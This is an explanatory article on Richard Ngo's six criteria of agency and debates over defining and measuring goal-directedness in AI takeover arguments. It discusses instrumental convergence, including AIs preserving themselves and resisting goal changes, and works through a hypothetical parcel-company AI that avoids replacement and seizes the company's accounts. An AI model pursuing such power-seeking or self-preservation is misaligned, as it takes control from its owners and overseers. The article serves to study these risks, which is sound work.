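# Richard Ngo's six criteria of agency: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility

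## The question the list was written to answer

Richard Ngo's six criteria of agency are abilities that, on his account, together make a system goal-directed: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. A system can have each to a greater or lesser degree. The list comes from Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a report on why advanced artificial intelligence might threaten humanity's existence. Ngo uses "agency" and "goal-directedness" interchangeably, and he wanted an account of this property because his report's argument depends on future AI systems having it.

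In a podcast interview, AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks because it has the same general intelligence that humans have. He granted that this is imprecise, since nobody yet understands general intelligence in mechanistic detail. The report concerns superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than any human.

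### The report and its author

Ngo had worked as a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind. Shortly before publishing the report, he left full-time technical safety research for a PhD because he had come to think that analysing the field's core arguments was more valuable and more neglected than doing more technical work. When AXRP interviewed him in March 2022, he was working on governance and forecasting at OpenAI and had designed a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals.

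Richard Ngo published *AGI safety from first principles* on 28 September 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The report has six sections and runs to about 15,000 words. Ngo had set out only to summarise other people's arguments, but he went further because he thought early work on the risks fitted modern machine learning poorly and the recent work was scattered and brief.

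### The second species argument

Ngo calls the argument he defends the "second species" argument. Humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AIs will eventually become better than humans at the tasks that keep humans in control. If those AIs do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made much the same point in his book *Human Compatible*, where he called it the "gorilla problem".

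Stated so briefly, the argument relies on several vague concepts, as Ngo admits. He therefore split it into four premises. In *AGI safety from first principles* he claims a significant chance, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, that:

1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned with human goals: the AIs will aim at outcomes that are undesirable by human standards, at the expense of what humans want.
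4. The development of such AIs will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Each premise has its own section in the report, and the six criteria belong to the section on the second. That premise is easy to overlook. In the AXRP interview, Ngo offered a thought experiment about the power of AGI: take 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists, speed up their thinking and their computers by a factor of 1,000, and ask what they could do after the equivalent of 500 or 1,000 years. Most people who try this will assume the scientists have ambitions, because real scientists do. But a fast and capable intellect doesn't necessarily have ambitions, and an AI without goals cannot have misaligned ones. The argument therefore needs premise 2 as a separate claim that the AI will have goals.

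Ngo himself thought it the weakest of the four. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles* he ranks his confidence in the premises, taking each one on the assumption that those before it are true. As probabilities, the ranking is

P(1) ≥ P(4 | 1, 2, 3) ≥ P(3 | 1, 2) ≥ P(2 | 1).

Ngo found it easier to believe that misaligned, superintelligent agents would take control than that superintelligent AIs would be agents with large-scale goals to begin with. He suspected that his reasoning about the goals of AGIs relied too much on the human case, but argued that it is very unclear how else to reason about generally intelligent systems. People expect AGI to matter because human history shows how much intelligence matters, but humans also had a relentless drive to survive and thrive, and without it their intelligence would have achieved nothing.

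Agency is also central to a parallel argument by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises against a background picture in which intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force and agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have reasons to seek power over humans. In the first essay of a later series, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith calls the second species argument the most succinct argument for AI risk, but warns that it is "very far from airtight". His compressed version has a single premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and a conclusion, that this is scary. Much of its force comes from the word "species". Members of a species compete and try to stay alive, so anyone who accepts the comparison has already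 accepted something close to agency. Ngo makes that assumption explicit in his second premise, so readers can dispute it.

### Three routes to power

Ngo distinguishes three reasons AIs might end up with power over humans. An AI might pursue power as an instrumental goal, because power helps it achieve something else. It might pursue power as a final goal, for its own sake. Or it might gain power without aiming at it, for example because humans gave it power.

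Following the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Ngo calls an agent "influence-seeking" if it pursues power, whether as a means or as an end. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argued that AI catastrophe would probably not take the familiar form of a malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. He told two other stories. In the first, machine learning produces "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence, much as competitive economies and natural ecosystems do. Such patterns can come to dominate a system's behaviour and cause sudden breakdowns. In the second, machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, and the damage accumulates slowly. Ngo classes this second story as a harm from structural change, which is outside the argument he is defending. He was inclined to give such scenarios little credence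 until someone had explored them more thoroughly.

Most of Ngo's discussion concerns power as a means to other goals, as did most earlier debate. He thought power as a final goal was important but underexplored, and discussed it briefly. He largely left aside power that an AI gains without aiming at it, because his subject was the danger from the intentional behaviour of advanced AIs.

These possibilities depend on the six criteria to very different degrees. People can hand power to a system that has no agency. Ngo notes that an AI with a final goal of gaining power might seek influence while lacking many of the six abilities. An AI that seeks power as a means to another goal needs more of them, because it has to see that power would help and then act on it. The goal itself also matters, since a highly agentic AI that aimed to remain subordinate to humans might never seek influence.

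### Instrumental convergence, and Ngo's condition on it

The case for expecting AIs to seek power as a means rests on the instrumental convergence thesis. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, formulated it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom was building on two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who wrote about the "basic drives" of advanced AI systems, but he found the word "drive" misleading because it suggests a felt urge. Most people feel no drive to file their tax returns, but do it because trouble with the tax authorities would get in the way of other things they want.

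Bostrom discusses five convergent instrumental goals. An agent whose final goal extends some way into the future can often make success more likely if it still exists then, so it has a reason to continue existing even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to resist changes to its final goals, because a future self with different goals would work towards something else. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources can also help it succeed. Ngo gives self-preservation, resource acquisition, technological development and self-improvement as examples of convergent goals, and uses them in place of a definition of "power".

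In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo argues that instrumental convergence leads to dangerous influence-seeking only in agents that meet two requirements. Their final goals must be large enough in scale to benefit from these instrumental goals, and they must identify and pursue the instrumental goals even when doing so leads to extreme outcomes. He calls this set of traits goal-directed agency. An AI that wants only a small, local result has little use for vast resources, and one with larger goals may never form a plan to get them.

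Bostrom had argued that small goals offer less protection than this suggests. A superintelligence that cared only about what happens on its home planet would still have reasons to harvest resources elsewhere, for instance to build defences around the planet or computers to work out how best to use it. His most extreme case is an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent never has a reason to stop if using the resources sacrifices nothing it values and no other action has a higher expected utility (the value of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities).

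The paperclip agent pursues its tiny goal to an extreme because Bostrom has stipulated an agent that maximises expected utility and loses none by continuing. A person asked for 32 paperclips would count them, perhaps twice, and stop. So the disagreement is at least as much about how an agent treats its goal as about how big the goal is. Ngo conceded something like this when a reader of the report raised a similar example. He replied that "large-scale" might be a bad word, since he partly meant how the agent thinks about its goal. He did not accept that a modest goal would become boundless by default. He considers it an open question whether this will happen in the agents that training actually produces.

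The human case is also inconclusive. People pursue convergent goals, such as earning and saving money, and it is easy to imagine a more intelligent being doing so better. But evolution also gave humans short-term drives, including a drive towards power itself, so it is hard to tell how much human influence-seeking comes from reasoning about distant ends. Ngo points out that humanity could conquer the world without anybody strategising over centuries, because many individuals each expanded their influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further afield.

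### What a system is for, and what it wants

Before asking whether an AI will have large-scale goals, we have to distinguish the system's design objective from the agent's own goals, since the word "goal" can mean either. The design objective is whatever its designers or a process of selection shaped it to do well at, while the agent's own goals are what it wants to achieve.

Ngo's first example is insects, which contribute to complex hierarchical societies because evolution gave them the necessary instincts, not because they understand those societies. He uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase for this, "competence without comprehension". The phrase also fits image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and Ngo thought it probably fitted the best game-playing systems of the time, AlphaStar (trained by DeepMind to play *StarCraft II*) and OpenAI Five (trained by OpenAI to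 play *Dota 2*). These systems could be very good at meeting their design objectives without understanding those objectives or how their actions helped to meet them.

His last example shows that the distinction does not separate dangerous systems from safe ones. Suppose someone builds an agent to accumulate power, say by playing the stock market, and it does so very well without understanding how its trades affect society. Accumulating power is its design objective, not its own goal. It may still become powerful without aiming to, and a theory of its motives would not account for that.

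### Tool AI and oracles

If competence can exist without goals, then perhaps very advanced AI could lack them. Ngo took this possibility seriously. He thought superintelligent AGIs might be even less focused than humans on large-scale goals. They might have small-scale goals, or deontological ones, which concern following rules such as never deceiving anyone and may give no incentive to pursue power. Or people might build "tool AIs", which would follow instructions very well but, like calculators, have no goals of their own.

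An oracle is an AI whose job is to answer questions. Ngo thought an agent could do this without planning, or without consequentialism, by which he meant choosing actions mainly for their outcomes. An oracle could be competent at its design objective of answering accurately without having goals of its own. It could also have the goal of helping its users understand the world, and Ngo expected that this kind might be much more useful. A user who saw only a few good answers could hardly tell which kind had written them, though the second premise of the argument is true of at most one.

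They differ in whether the system has a goal of its own, and Ngo needed an account of what that involves. He considered three existing ones: expected utility maximisation from decision theory, Dennett's intentional stance from philosophy, and mesa-optimisation, a recent idea from machine learning. He concluded that none of them helped to predict what goals an AGI would have. He proposed identifying the cognitive capacities an AGI would need to pursue goals at all, and then asking how each might develop.

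## Why Ngo set aside three earlier definitions of agency

Expected utility maximisation and Dennett's intentional stance are behavioural definitions of agency, based only on what a system does in response to its inputs. Mesa-optimisation is a cognitive definition, based on how a system arrives at what it does. Ngo thought all three fell short, but he concluded that a good definition would have to be cognitive.

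### Expected utility maximisation

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, provided its preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency axioms. One axiom requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Alignment researchers often call this consistency "coherence", but Ngo uses the word for a system's internal unity in carrying out one plan. The theorem alone does not show that a superintelligence would be consistent, maximise some utility function and therefore relentlessly pursue a goal out in the world.

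The last step fails. As Ngo puts it in *AGI safety from first principles*, utility functions are such a broad formalism that practically any behaviour maximises one of them. The construction that shows this is short. Take a robot that does nothing except twitch. Let h stand for a complete history of everything the robot observes and does, and let h* be the history it actually produces. Now define

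U(h) = 1 if h = h*, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

No history is worth more than 1, and twitching produces a history worth 1, so twitching is optimal. If chance affects what the robot observes, we can assign 1 to every history in which the robot responds as it is disposed to respond, and 0 to the rest. Its expected utility is then 1 whatever happens. The same method works for a rock. It even works for someone who pays to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, because that person may value the history in which they make all three trades, even though the trades clearly seem to violate the axioms.

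Nobody can write down this function without first knowing what the robot will do, so it can't be used to predict the robot's behaviour. Ngo objects that we therefore learn nothing about how a future AGI will behave from the claim that it will maximise some utility function. The claim that it will maximise the number of paperclips rules out almost all other behaviour, but only because it specifies paperclips as the goal.

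Reviewers argued over this in comments on Ngo's draft. Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, objected at first and then changed his mind. Ben Garfinkel and Matthew Graves separated logical constraints from claims about which goals are typical. The distinction matters because the twitching robot refutes only the idea that logic alone constrains behaviour. It might well still be true that the agents people build will tend to have goals of a certain kind, such as simple ones about the outside world, but that claim needs evidence about how people build agents, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't provide.

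Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, then contrasted a bitcoin miner with a simple hasher, and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied to him. A hasher turns any input into a string of digits by a fixed rule. A miner applies such a rule to different inputs until an output falls below a target value. A utility function exists for each. A description of the miner in terms of a goal is short and lets you predict how changing the target would affect the length of its search, but a similar description of the hasher only restates its rule.

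Some people have tried to draw stronger conclusions from utility theory. Ngo cites an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, that deferring to humans is an unnatural way for a mind to work, while pursuing a simple utility function is not. If so, training would tend to produce utility maximisers for reasons that the formalism itself leaves out. Ngo responds that this argument relies on an intuitive sense of which kinds of cognition are natural. He says people need to understand what makes cognition natural to build safe AGI, but have hardly investigated it.

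### The intentional stance

Dennett proposes treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires, working out what it would rationally do, and checking whether the prediction comes true. A system counts as an agent to the extent that this method predicts its behavior better than the alternatives do. Chess programs are the usual example. Predicting a program's moves from its circuits is hopeless, but treating it as wanting to win makes it fairly easy to predict that it will take an undefended queen.

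Ngo partly agrees, and accepts in particular that calling a system an agent is a modelling choice that makes sense only at some levels of abstraction. But the prediction about the queen works because everyone already knows that the program is trying to win at chess. The method requires knowing in advance which goals a system is likely to have, and we lack that knowledge for a neural network with a trillion parameters. People have good intuitions about human goals and how they lead to action, but a theory of agency was supposed to establish whether those intuitions carry over to artificial minds.

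Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who later co-wrote a 2021 literature review on goal-directedness, replied in the comments under the report. He agreed that the intentional stance needs some assumption about goals, but disagreed that this makes it very hard to apply to neural networks. He argued that goals are compressed, meaning that a goal has a short description compared with the behaviour it explains. There are not many short descriptions, so an observer has relatively few candidates to try. This also deals with the example of the twitching robot, because the robot's utility function is as long as its whole history.

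How simple a goal is depends on the concepts used to describe it, though Shimi may be right that there are few simple goals. "Get the coffee" is a short description for us because we have the concept of coffee. Ngo expects an agent to frame its goals in whatever concepts it has, and an observer who lacks those concepts will find the descriptions long and strange. But Ngo also guessed that an AGI's goals would resemble high-level human thought. Shimi reasonably asked how this fitted with Ngo's case against Dennett, which relied on the worry that the goals might be unlike ours. If Ngo's guess is right, the intentional stance would work better than he allows.

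Shimi had a different complaint about the intentional stance, which is that it gives no way to compute how goal-directed a system is.

Ngo's other objection, which also applies to utility theory, is that the framework does not account for bounded rationality, the fact that a system can be trying to achieve something without taking the best actions to achieve it. Suppose a man walks north from a station when his hotel is to the south. If we looked only at his behaviour and assumed that he chooses well, we would infer that he wants to get away from the hotel. If we could also see that he is holding the map upside down, we would infer that he wants to reach it. Ngo concludes that to find the goals of such systems we have to examine the structure of their cognition, rather than treat them as black boxes that turn inputs into outputs.

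### Mesa-optimisation

Evan Hubinger and his co-authors had already offered a cognitive definition in their paper on risks from learned optimisation. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A mesa-optimiser is an optimiser that training has produced. Training is itself an optimiser, because it searches for a model that scores well, and nothing guarantees that the mesa-optimiser will share its objective.

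Ngo called this definition a promising start. His main difficulty was with the phrase "explicitly represented". A programmer can point to the line of a chess program that scores positions, but nobody can point to anything like that in a human brain, and Ngo asks what, if anything, a brain represents explicitly. If it represents nothing explicitly, the definition excludes humans, who are our clearest example of agents. He also thought the definition too broad, because it does not separate planners like humans from "local" optimisers such as gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by adjusting their parameters in small steps. Gradient descent searches using an explicit objective, but it doesn't consider a future and work out how to bring it about.

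*Commentary on AGI Safety From First Principles*, a reader's response to the report, agrees that "explicit representation" is a tricky term but defends the idea behind it. Any behaviour looks goal-directed in some context, so a useful concept of agency seems to require that the system represent its goal internally. If such a system is knocked off course, it can work out a new path, which it could not do without some representation of its goal.

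Adam Gleave, another reviewer of Ngo's draft, objected to definitions that depend on implementation at all. His example was a lookup table that lists every possible sequence of inputs and, next to each, the output that a clever and power-hungry planner would give. The table considers no plans and prefers no outcomes, so it seems not to count as an agent under a cognitive definition. Yet it is just as dangerous as the planner, because it does everything the planner would do.

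Ngo's reason for wanting a cognitive definition mostly holds up against this objection. He wants to predict what unfamiliar systems will do. Anyone with the complete table would already have every prediction, but the people who train a neural network see only a sample of its behaviour, and what goes on inside it is evidence about the rest. The table would also be impossible to build. A system that receives just 100 yes-or-no inputs would need about 10³⁰ rows, and something would have to work out what to write in each of them, presumably by planning. Still, the objection shows that cognition matters here as a guide to behaviour. A system that reliably seized power would be dangerous even if it did so by a process that met none of Ngo's criteria, and so did not count as an agent.

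Shimi's more serious objection was that the six criteria hide the difficulty Ngo had found in mesa-optimisation. Ngo had listed the ingredients of optimisation separately, but a system that chooses between plans still needs some way to judge them. That requires representing the value of outcomes, which again raises the question of what "represent" means. Shimi thought Hubinger's version was better in one respect, because an explicitly represented objective is such an odd notion that it clearly needs to be clarified or replaced, whereas a reader of Ngo's list might not notice that anything was missing.

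Ngo partly conceded this, agreeing that the matter needed much more clarification. He thought the difference was that Hubinger's definition requires a system to represent an objective function, while his own relies more on the system representing the values of particular choices. This is a weaker requirement, since many people can tell which of two flats they would rather live in but could not state the function that ranks all flats. But Ngo said he did not know how much of an improvement it was, and it leaves the central term unexplained. Shimi allowed that Ngo's approach might turn out better in the long run if splitting up the question led someone to a less weird way of defining the objective.

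### Measuring agency from behaviour

Ngo's rejection of behavioural definitions seemed easier to defend in 2020 than it does now, because researchers have since repaired some of the faults he found. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Under this measure, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour better than chance by assuming it is optimising that function.

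Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The hypothesis is that it values getting the cheese at +1 and missing it at −1. A perfect maximiser would go towards the cheese every time, so to allow for imperfect agents the method considers a whole family of mice, from hopeless to perfect. For each level of success, it picks the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of competence. With a single decision, these behaviours have the form

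π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d, s]),

where s is the situation, d is the decision, and β measures how reliably the mouse chooses the better option. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. The score of the mouse's actual behaviour π, for a decision with n options, is

MEG = max over β of E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)].

The first logarithm measures how well the best-fitting member of the family predicts the mouse. The second subtracts what a random guess would score. Here the best fit is β = log 2, which gives the mouse an 80% chance of getting the cheese. The average log-probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure depends on how unlikely the result is to be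 an accident, regardless of its direction.

The measure answers Shimi's complaint that the intentional stance gives nothing to compute. It also partly answers Ngo's complaint about bounded rationality, because a mediocre mouse still scores as goal-directed if its errors are random. But the man with his map upside down errs systematically. He would score as strongly goal-directed with respect to the hotel, and the score would not show whether he wants to reach it or avoid it.

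The problem of the twitching robot recurs in MacDermott and colleagues' measure if the utility function may depend on the system's own actions. They point out that every deterministic system then gets the maximum score, given a rich enough class of utility functions. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore tell you little. They avoid this by measuring goal-directedness only towards other things, such as where the cheese ends up. They mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative, which is close to Shimi's idea about compression.

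But the score depends on which variables someone chooses to measure. If a system is pursuing a goal that those variables leave out, its score can be misleadingly low, so the authors advise treating the score as the evidence provided by a particular set of variables. Ngo objected that Dennett's definition requires you to know roughly which goals to look for. With this measure you don't need to know the exact goal, since it can search over all utility functions on the chosen variables, but you still have to choose the variables.

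A small experiment shows how much the choice of hypothesis matters. In a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top, the researchers made the agent's task easier by widening the goal from one square to as many as four, and scored the best possible behaviour each time. The score with respect to the real goal fell as the task got easier, because doing well at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. The score stayed high when the method could search for the utility function that fitted best. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a false goal of reaching those squares in particular predicted its behaviour better than the true goal did.

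The measure also applies only to situations where someone has observed the system. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them into different situations. This is the most serious limit for Ngo's purposes, because the worry about AGI is what it will do in circumstances unlike its training. MacDermott and colleagues say that reverse-engineering a network's algorithms might reveal its goals more robustly, though in 2024 they judged behavioural methods more tractable.

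### Doubts about looking inside

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), of the University of Copenhagen, argue that neither approach can measure goal-directedness objectively. If the cheese is removed, the mouse's wandering can't be distinguished from a search for it. The same problem arises if the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. These objections are weaker than they appear. The 2024 measure gives a score of zero when a system cannot affect the outcome, which is reasonable if the score represents evidence of goal-directedness, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such problems could be fixed fairly easily.

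Their point about granularity is better. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it is unclear whether it would still come if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. For any goal there is a slightly more specific one that fits the same behaviour, and outside toy examples there are far too many to test. They also consider a second mouse that may be competing with the first. If so, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. The known methods for solving such games need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows.

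Ngo could agree with all of that, since it is an argument against judging from behaviour. However, Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise mechanistic approaches, which try to find goals in a model's internal states, and this criticism applies to cognitive definitions too. Different systems may pursue the same goal by completely different internal means, so a detector trained on some may fail on others. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse that is aware only of looking for something yellow may be looking for cheese, and inspecting its brain would not reveal that. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a 2024 study in which neurons in mice tracked progress through a task. On their reading, the mice did not need to represent a goal explicitly to reach it. If that is right, it counts against the *Commentary*'s claim that correcting course requires a representation of the target.

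Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a second classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they infer that networks do not encode goals directly. That seems a lot to conclude from this result. The networks were tiny classifiers with no plans to find, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure may be due to the kind of second classifier they used. Other researchers usually look at a network's activations, the values it computes while working on a particular input, rather than its raw weights.

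In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, by asking it to find its way to a goal square through text grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. From its behaviour alone, the model looked goal-directed but distractible. When the researchers left a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned from its training data that keys in games are worth having.

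They then trained probes, small networks that extract information from the model's activations, to recover its representation of the grid. The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the model and the goal roughly where they were, but recovered the walls only vaguely. This let the researchers test the case of the upside-down map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the grid that the model seemed to represent. An observer who saw only the behaviour would have attributed those moves to a lack of purpose, though the cause may have been an inaccurate map.

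That is the kind of evidence Ngo hoped a cognitive approach would supply, though it is weaker than it sounds. Overall, the real grid still predicted the model's moves better than the decoded one did. The researchers also altered the activations to shift the apparent position of the model or the goal, but the model's choices changed only when they intervened in every layer at once. They therefore leave open whether the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves. In addition, the probes recovered the model's beliefs about the grid but not its desire to reach the goal square, which the researchers knew from the prompt.

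## The six criteria as a list, and how a system is scored on them

Ngo's alternative to the three earlier definitions was to be more specific about the thinking he expected a goal-directed system to do. He compared agency with intelligence. Being intelligent involves applying a range of abilities, and being goal-directed involves applying some further ones. He lists six:

1. Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
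2. Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, which Ngo calls plans, including long ones.
3. Consequentialism: it ranks these plans by how valuable their outcomes would be.
4. Scale: effects that are far away or far in the future make a difference to which plan it chooses.
5. Coherence: all its parts work together, "internally unified" behind the one plan it considers best.
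6. Flexibility: it can adapt its plans as circumstances change, "rather than just continuing the same patterns of behaviour".

Read in order, the definitions describe a system making one decision and carrying it out. It knows that it can act, considers many possible plans, and ranks them by their results, including distant ones. Then it puts its whole effort into the best plan and adapts it if something goes wrong. The last four definitions refer back to plans, so it isn't obvious that the six criteria can vary independently.

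The word "applying" distinguishes agency from intelligence, which Ngo treats as what a system could do, whether or not it has any motive to do it. A system scores high on planning only if it actually considers long plans. One that could work out a ten-year strategy but never does might be very intelligent and still score low on this criterion.

Each criterion defines a spectrum, and Daniel Filan, who interviewed Ngo for AXRP, pictured them as sliders, any of which might be set low. Ngo called the list a good starting point and the right type of analysis, but not a precise or complete characterisation of agency. He thought it showed that agency takes a combination of abilities, so there are many ways to be less than maximally agentic. An AI could score very high on some criteria and very low on others. For some criteria, it's hard to say what the maximum would be. A plan can always be longer,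 for example, whereas complete unity behind one plan seems to be the most coherence a system could have.

### Why these six

Ngo doesn't derive the list from a theory, argue that there are exactly six relevant abilities, or explain how he chose them. One plausible reason for his choice is his interest in AIs that seek power as a means to something else, though his report doesn't say so. On this reading, each criterion rules out one way that an agent could have a goal but never seek power.

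An AI that runs a parcel company and wants it to deliver as many parcels as possible over the next twenty years would do better if its owners could not replace it and if it controlled more money. If it lacks self-awareness, its picture of the world includes vans, depots and customers but not the AI itself, so it can't notice that being replaced would affect deliveries. If it lacks planning, it may know that its owners could replace it but never consider anything more complex than tomorrow's routes.

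Suppose the AI does think of a plan to take control of the company's accounts. If it lacks consequentialism, it may reject the plan because its habits or rules forbid it, even if the plan would lead to many more parcels. The plan also takes effort this month and brings benefits over years, so an AI that lacks scale will consider only the effort. An AI without coherence may judge the plan best and still not carry it out, because part of it is working towards something else. The owners will probably object, and an inflexible AI will then fail at the first setback.

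This reading fits Ngo's two requirements for instrumental convergence to become dangerous. Scale makes an agent's goals large enough that power would help achieve them. Self-awareness and planning help the agent identify the means to power, while consequentialism, coherence and flexibility help it pursue those means.

One reader who commented under the report understood the list in much the same way. The reader imagined two systems trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved mathematical conjecture. One system thinks about the proof, while the other seizes power and converts the galaxy into a supercomputer before looking for the proof. The reader would say that both have the same goal but the second has more agency, because it is self-aware and considers more sophisticated and diverse plans on a larger scale. The reader had assumed that Ngo introduced the six criteria to capture this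 difference.

The reconstruction also explains why intelligence isn't on the list. An AI that knew nothing about banks or people would also fail to take over the company, but it would fail for lack of intelligence, which Ngo's first premise already covers. The list seems odder as an account of agency in general, because it includes scale. Someone planning a dinner party is clearly pursuing a goal, and doesn't need to care about large distances or long time horizons to do it. Scale seems to be on the list because Ngo's subject was the risk of AIs taking control of the world.

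### Ngo's gradings of example systems

Ngo briefly graded a handful of systems without using numbers. A calculator probably meets none of the criteria. A GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes people based on traffic congestion, and it may have some of the other traits slightly. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to various degrees, but he doesn't grade them on the other three criteria. An oracle could lack either planning or consequentialism. AGI as traditionally conceived has all six traits. Humans fall short because, in Ngo's view, we are far from fully consequentialist and are sometimes internally conflicted.

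How the navigator scores depends on what we compare it with. It can compare many routes before picking one, and it finds another as soon as the driver misses a turn. That is excellent planning and flexibility for a system that deals only with a road map. Ngo's "only slightly" makes sense if the comparison is with everything an agent could do in the real world, of which choosing roads is a tiny part.

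The same question arises with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Ben Garfinkel called it "only a little bit agenty" in a comment on Ngo's draft. Ngo published the comments as *Commentary on AGI Safety From First Principles*. Garfinkel agreed that agency is a spectrum but used different dimensions. For him, a system is more of an agent the more useful and natural it is to explain its behaviour by its goals, and the further those goals lie in the future and outside the domain in which it acts. It is useful to think of AlphaGo as trying to win, but not as having goals beyond the end of the game or outside Go. Humans also lose marks by this standard, because long-term goals don't explain much of what they do, such as watching television for hours.

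AlphaGo would do well on four of Ngo's criteria if it were judged only within the world of Go. It looks many moves ahead, prefers moves that lead to a win, plays the one it judges best and adapts to its opponent's moves. Compared with an agent in the real world, it would score near the bottom on almost every criterion. Ngo's definition of planning requires "a wide range" of plans, which suggests that the real world is the standard, but he doesn't say so explicitly.

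### Combining the scores

Ngo gives no rule for combining the six scores into one. He came closest in a reply to Adam Shimi, who doubted that a goal-directed agent must have one goal forever. Ngo agreed, though he thought such an agent needs to keep a goal for more than a few minutes. He said we should classify a system as a goal-directed agent if it scores highly on most of the criteria, even if it doesn't score perfectly on all of them.

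If one system scores at least as high as another on every criterion, and higher on at least one, it is more agentic however we weigh the criteria. Ngo's calculator, navigator and traditional AGI can be ranked this way. But comparing an oracle that plans without being consequentialist to a system that is consequentialist without planning requires a rule for weighing the criteria, and many comparisons between real systems probably do too.

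An example with invented numbers, scoring each criterion from 0 to 10, shows how much the choice of rule matters. System A gets 6 on every criterion. System B gets 7 on every criterion except scale, where it gets 1 because almost none of its goals extend beyond today.

| Rule | System A | System B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 36 | 36 | Tie |
| Product | 46,656 | 16,807 | A |
| Minimum | 6 | 1 | A |
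| Number of scores of 7 or more | 0 | 5 | B |

A sum lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so B's extra points on five criteria exactly cancel its deficit in scale. Of the sum, the product and the minimum, the sum comes closest to Ngo's "most of these criteria", because one low score doesn't rule a system out. Strictly, though, his phrase describes a count of the criteria on which a system scores highly. If "highly" means 7 or more, B is an agent and A is not.

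The product and the minimum suit a risk that needs every ability at once. In the parcel company, failing at any one point stops the AI from taking power. Suppose a score of 7 means a 70% chance of getting past a point, a score of 6 means 60%, and so on, and that these chances are independent. The chance of getting past all six is then the product, which is 4.7% for A and 1.7% for B. The minimum is the better rule if the weakest ability limits the system however strong the others are. By either rule, A is more dangerous, although only B counts as an agent.

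People who measure general intelligence have to make the same choice. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), where "coherence" means having evenly developed abilities, uses a family of averages with an exponent p that controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the average is

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks systems just as the product does, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. System A gets 6 at every setting. System B gets 6 at p = 1, 5.1 at p = 0, 3.5 at p = −1 and 1 in the limit. The ordinary average can be high even when one score is disastrously low, while improving any score but the weakest leaves the minimum unchanged.

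B's low risk score is also fragile. If B's score for scale rises from 1 to 3, the sum rises by only 2, but the product triples to 50,421 and overtakes A's. A system could also get a missing ability from another system. The reader's response to Ngo's report describes a less competent AI that plays the stock market and consults a superintelligent oracle about how to maximise its profit. The oracle alone might score close to zero for consequentialism, but the pair would not. Anyone who relies on the product or the minimum therefore has to decide what counts as part of the system.

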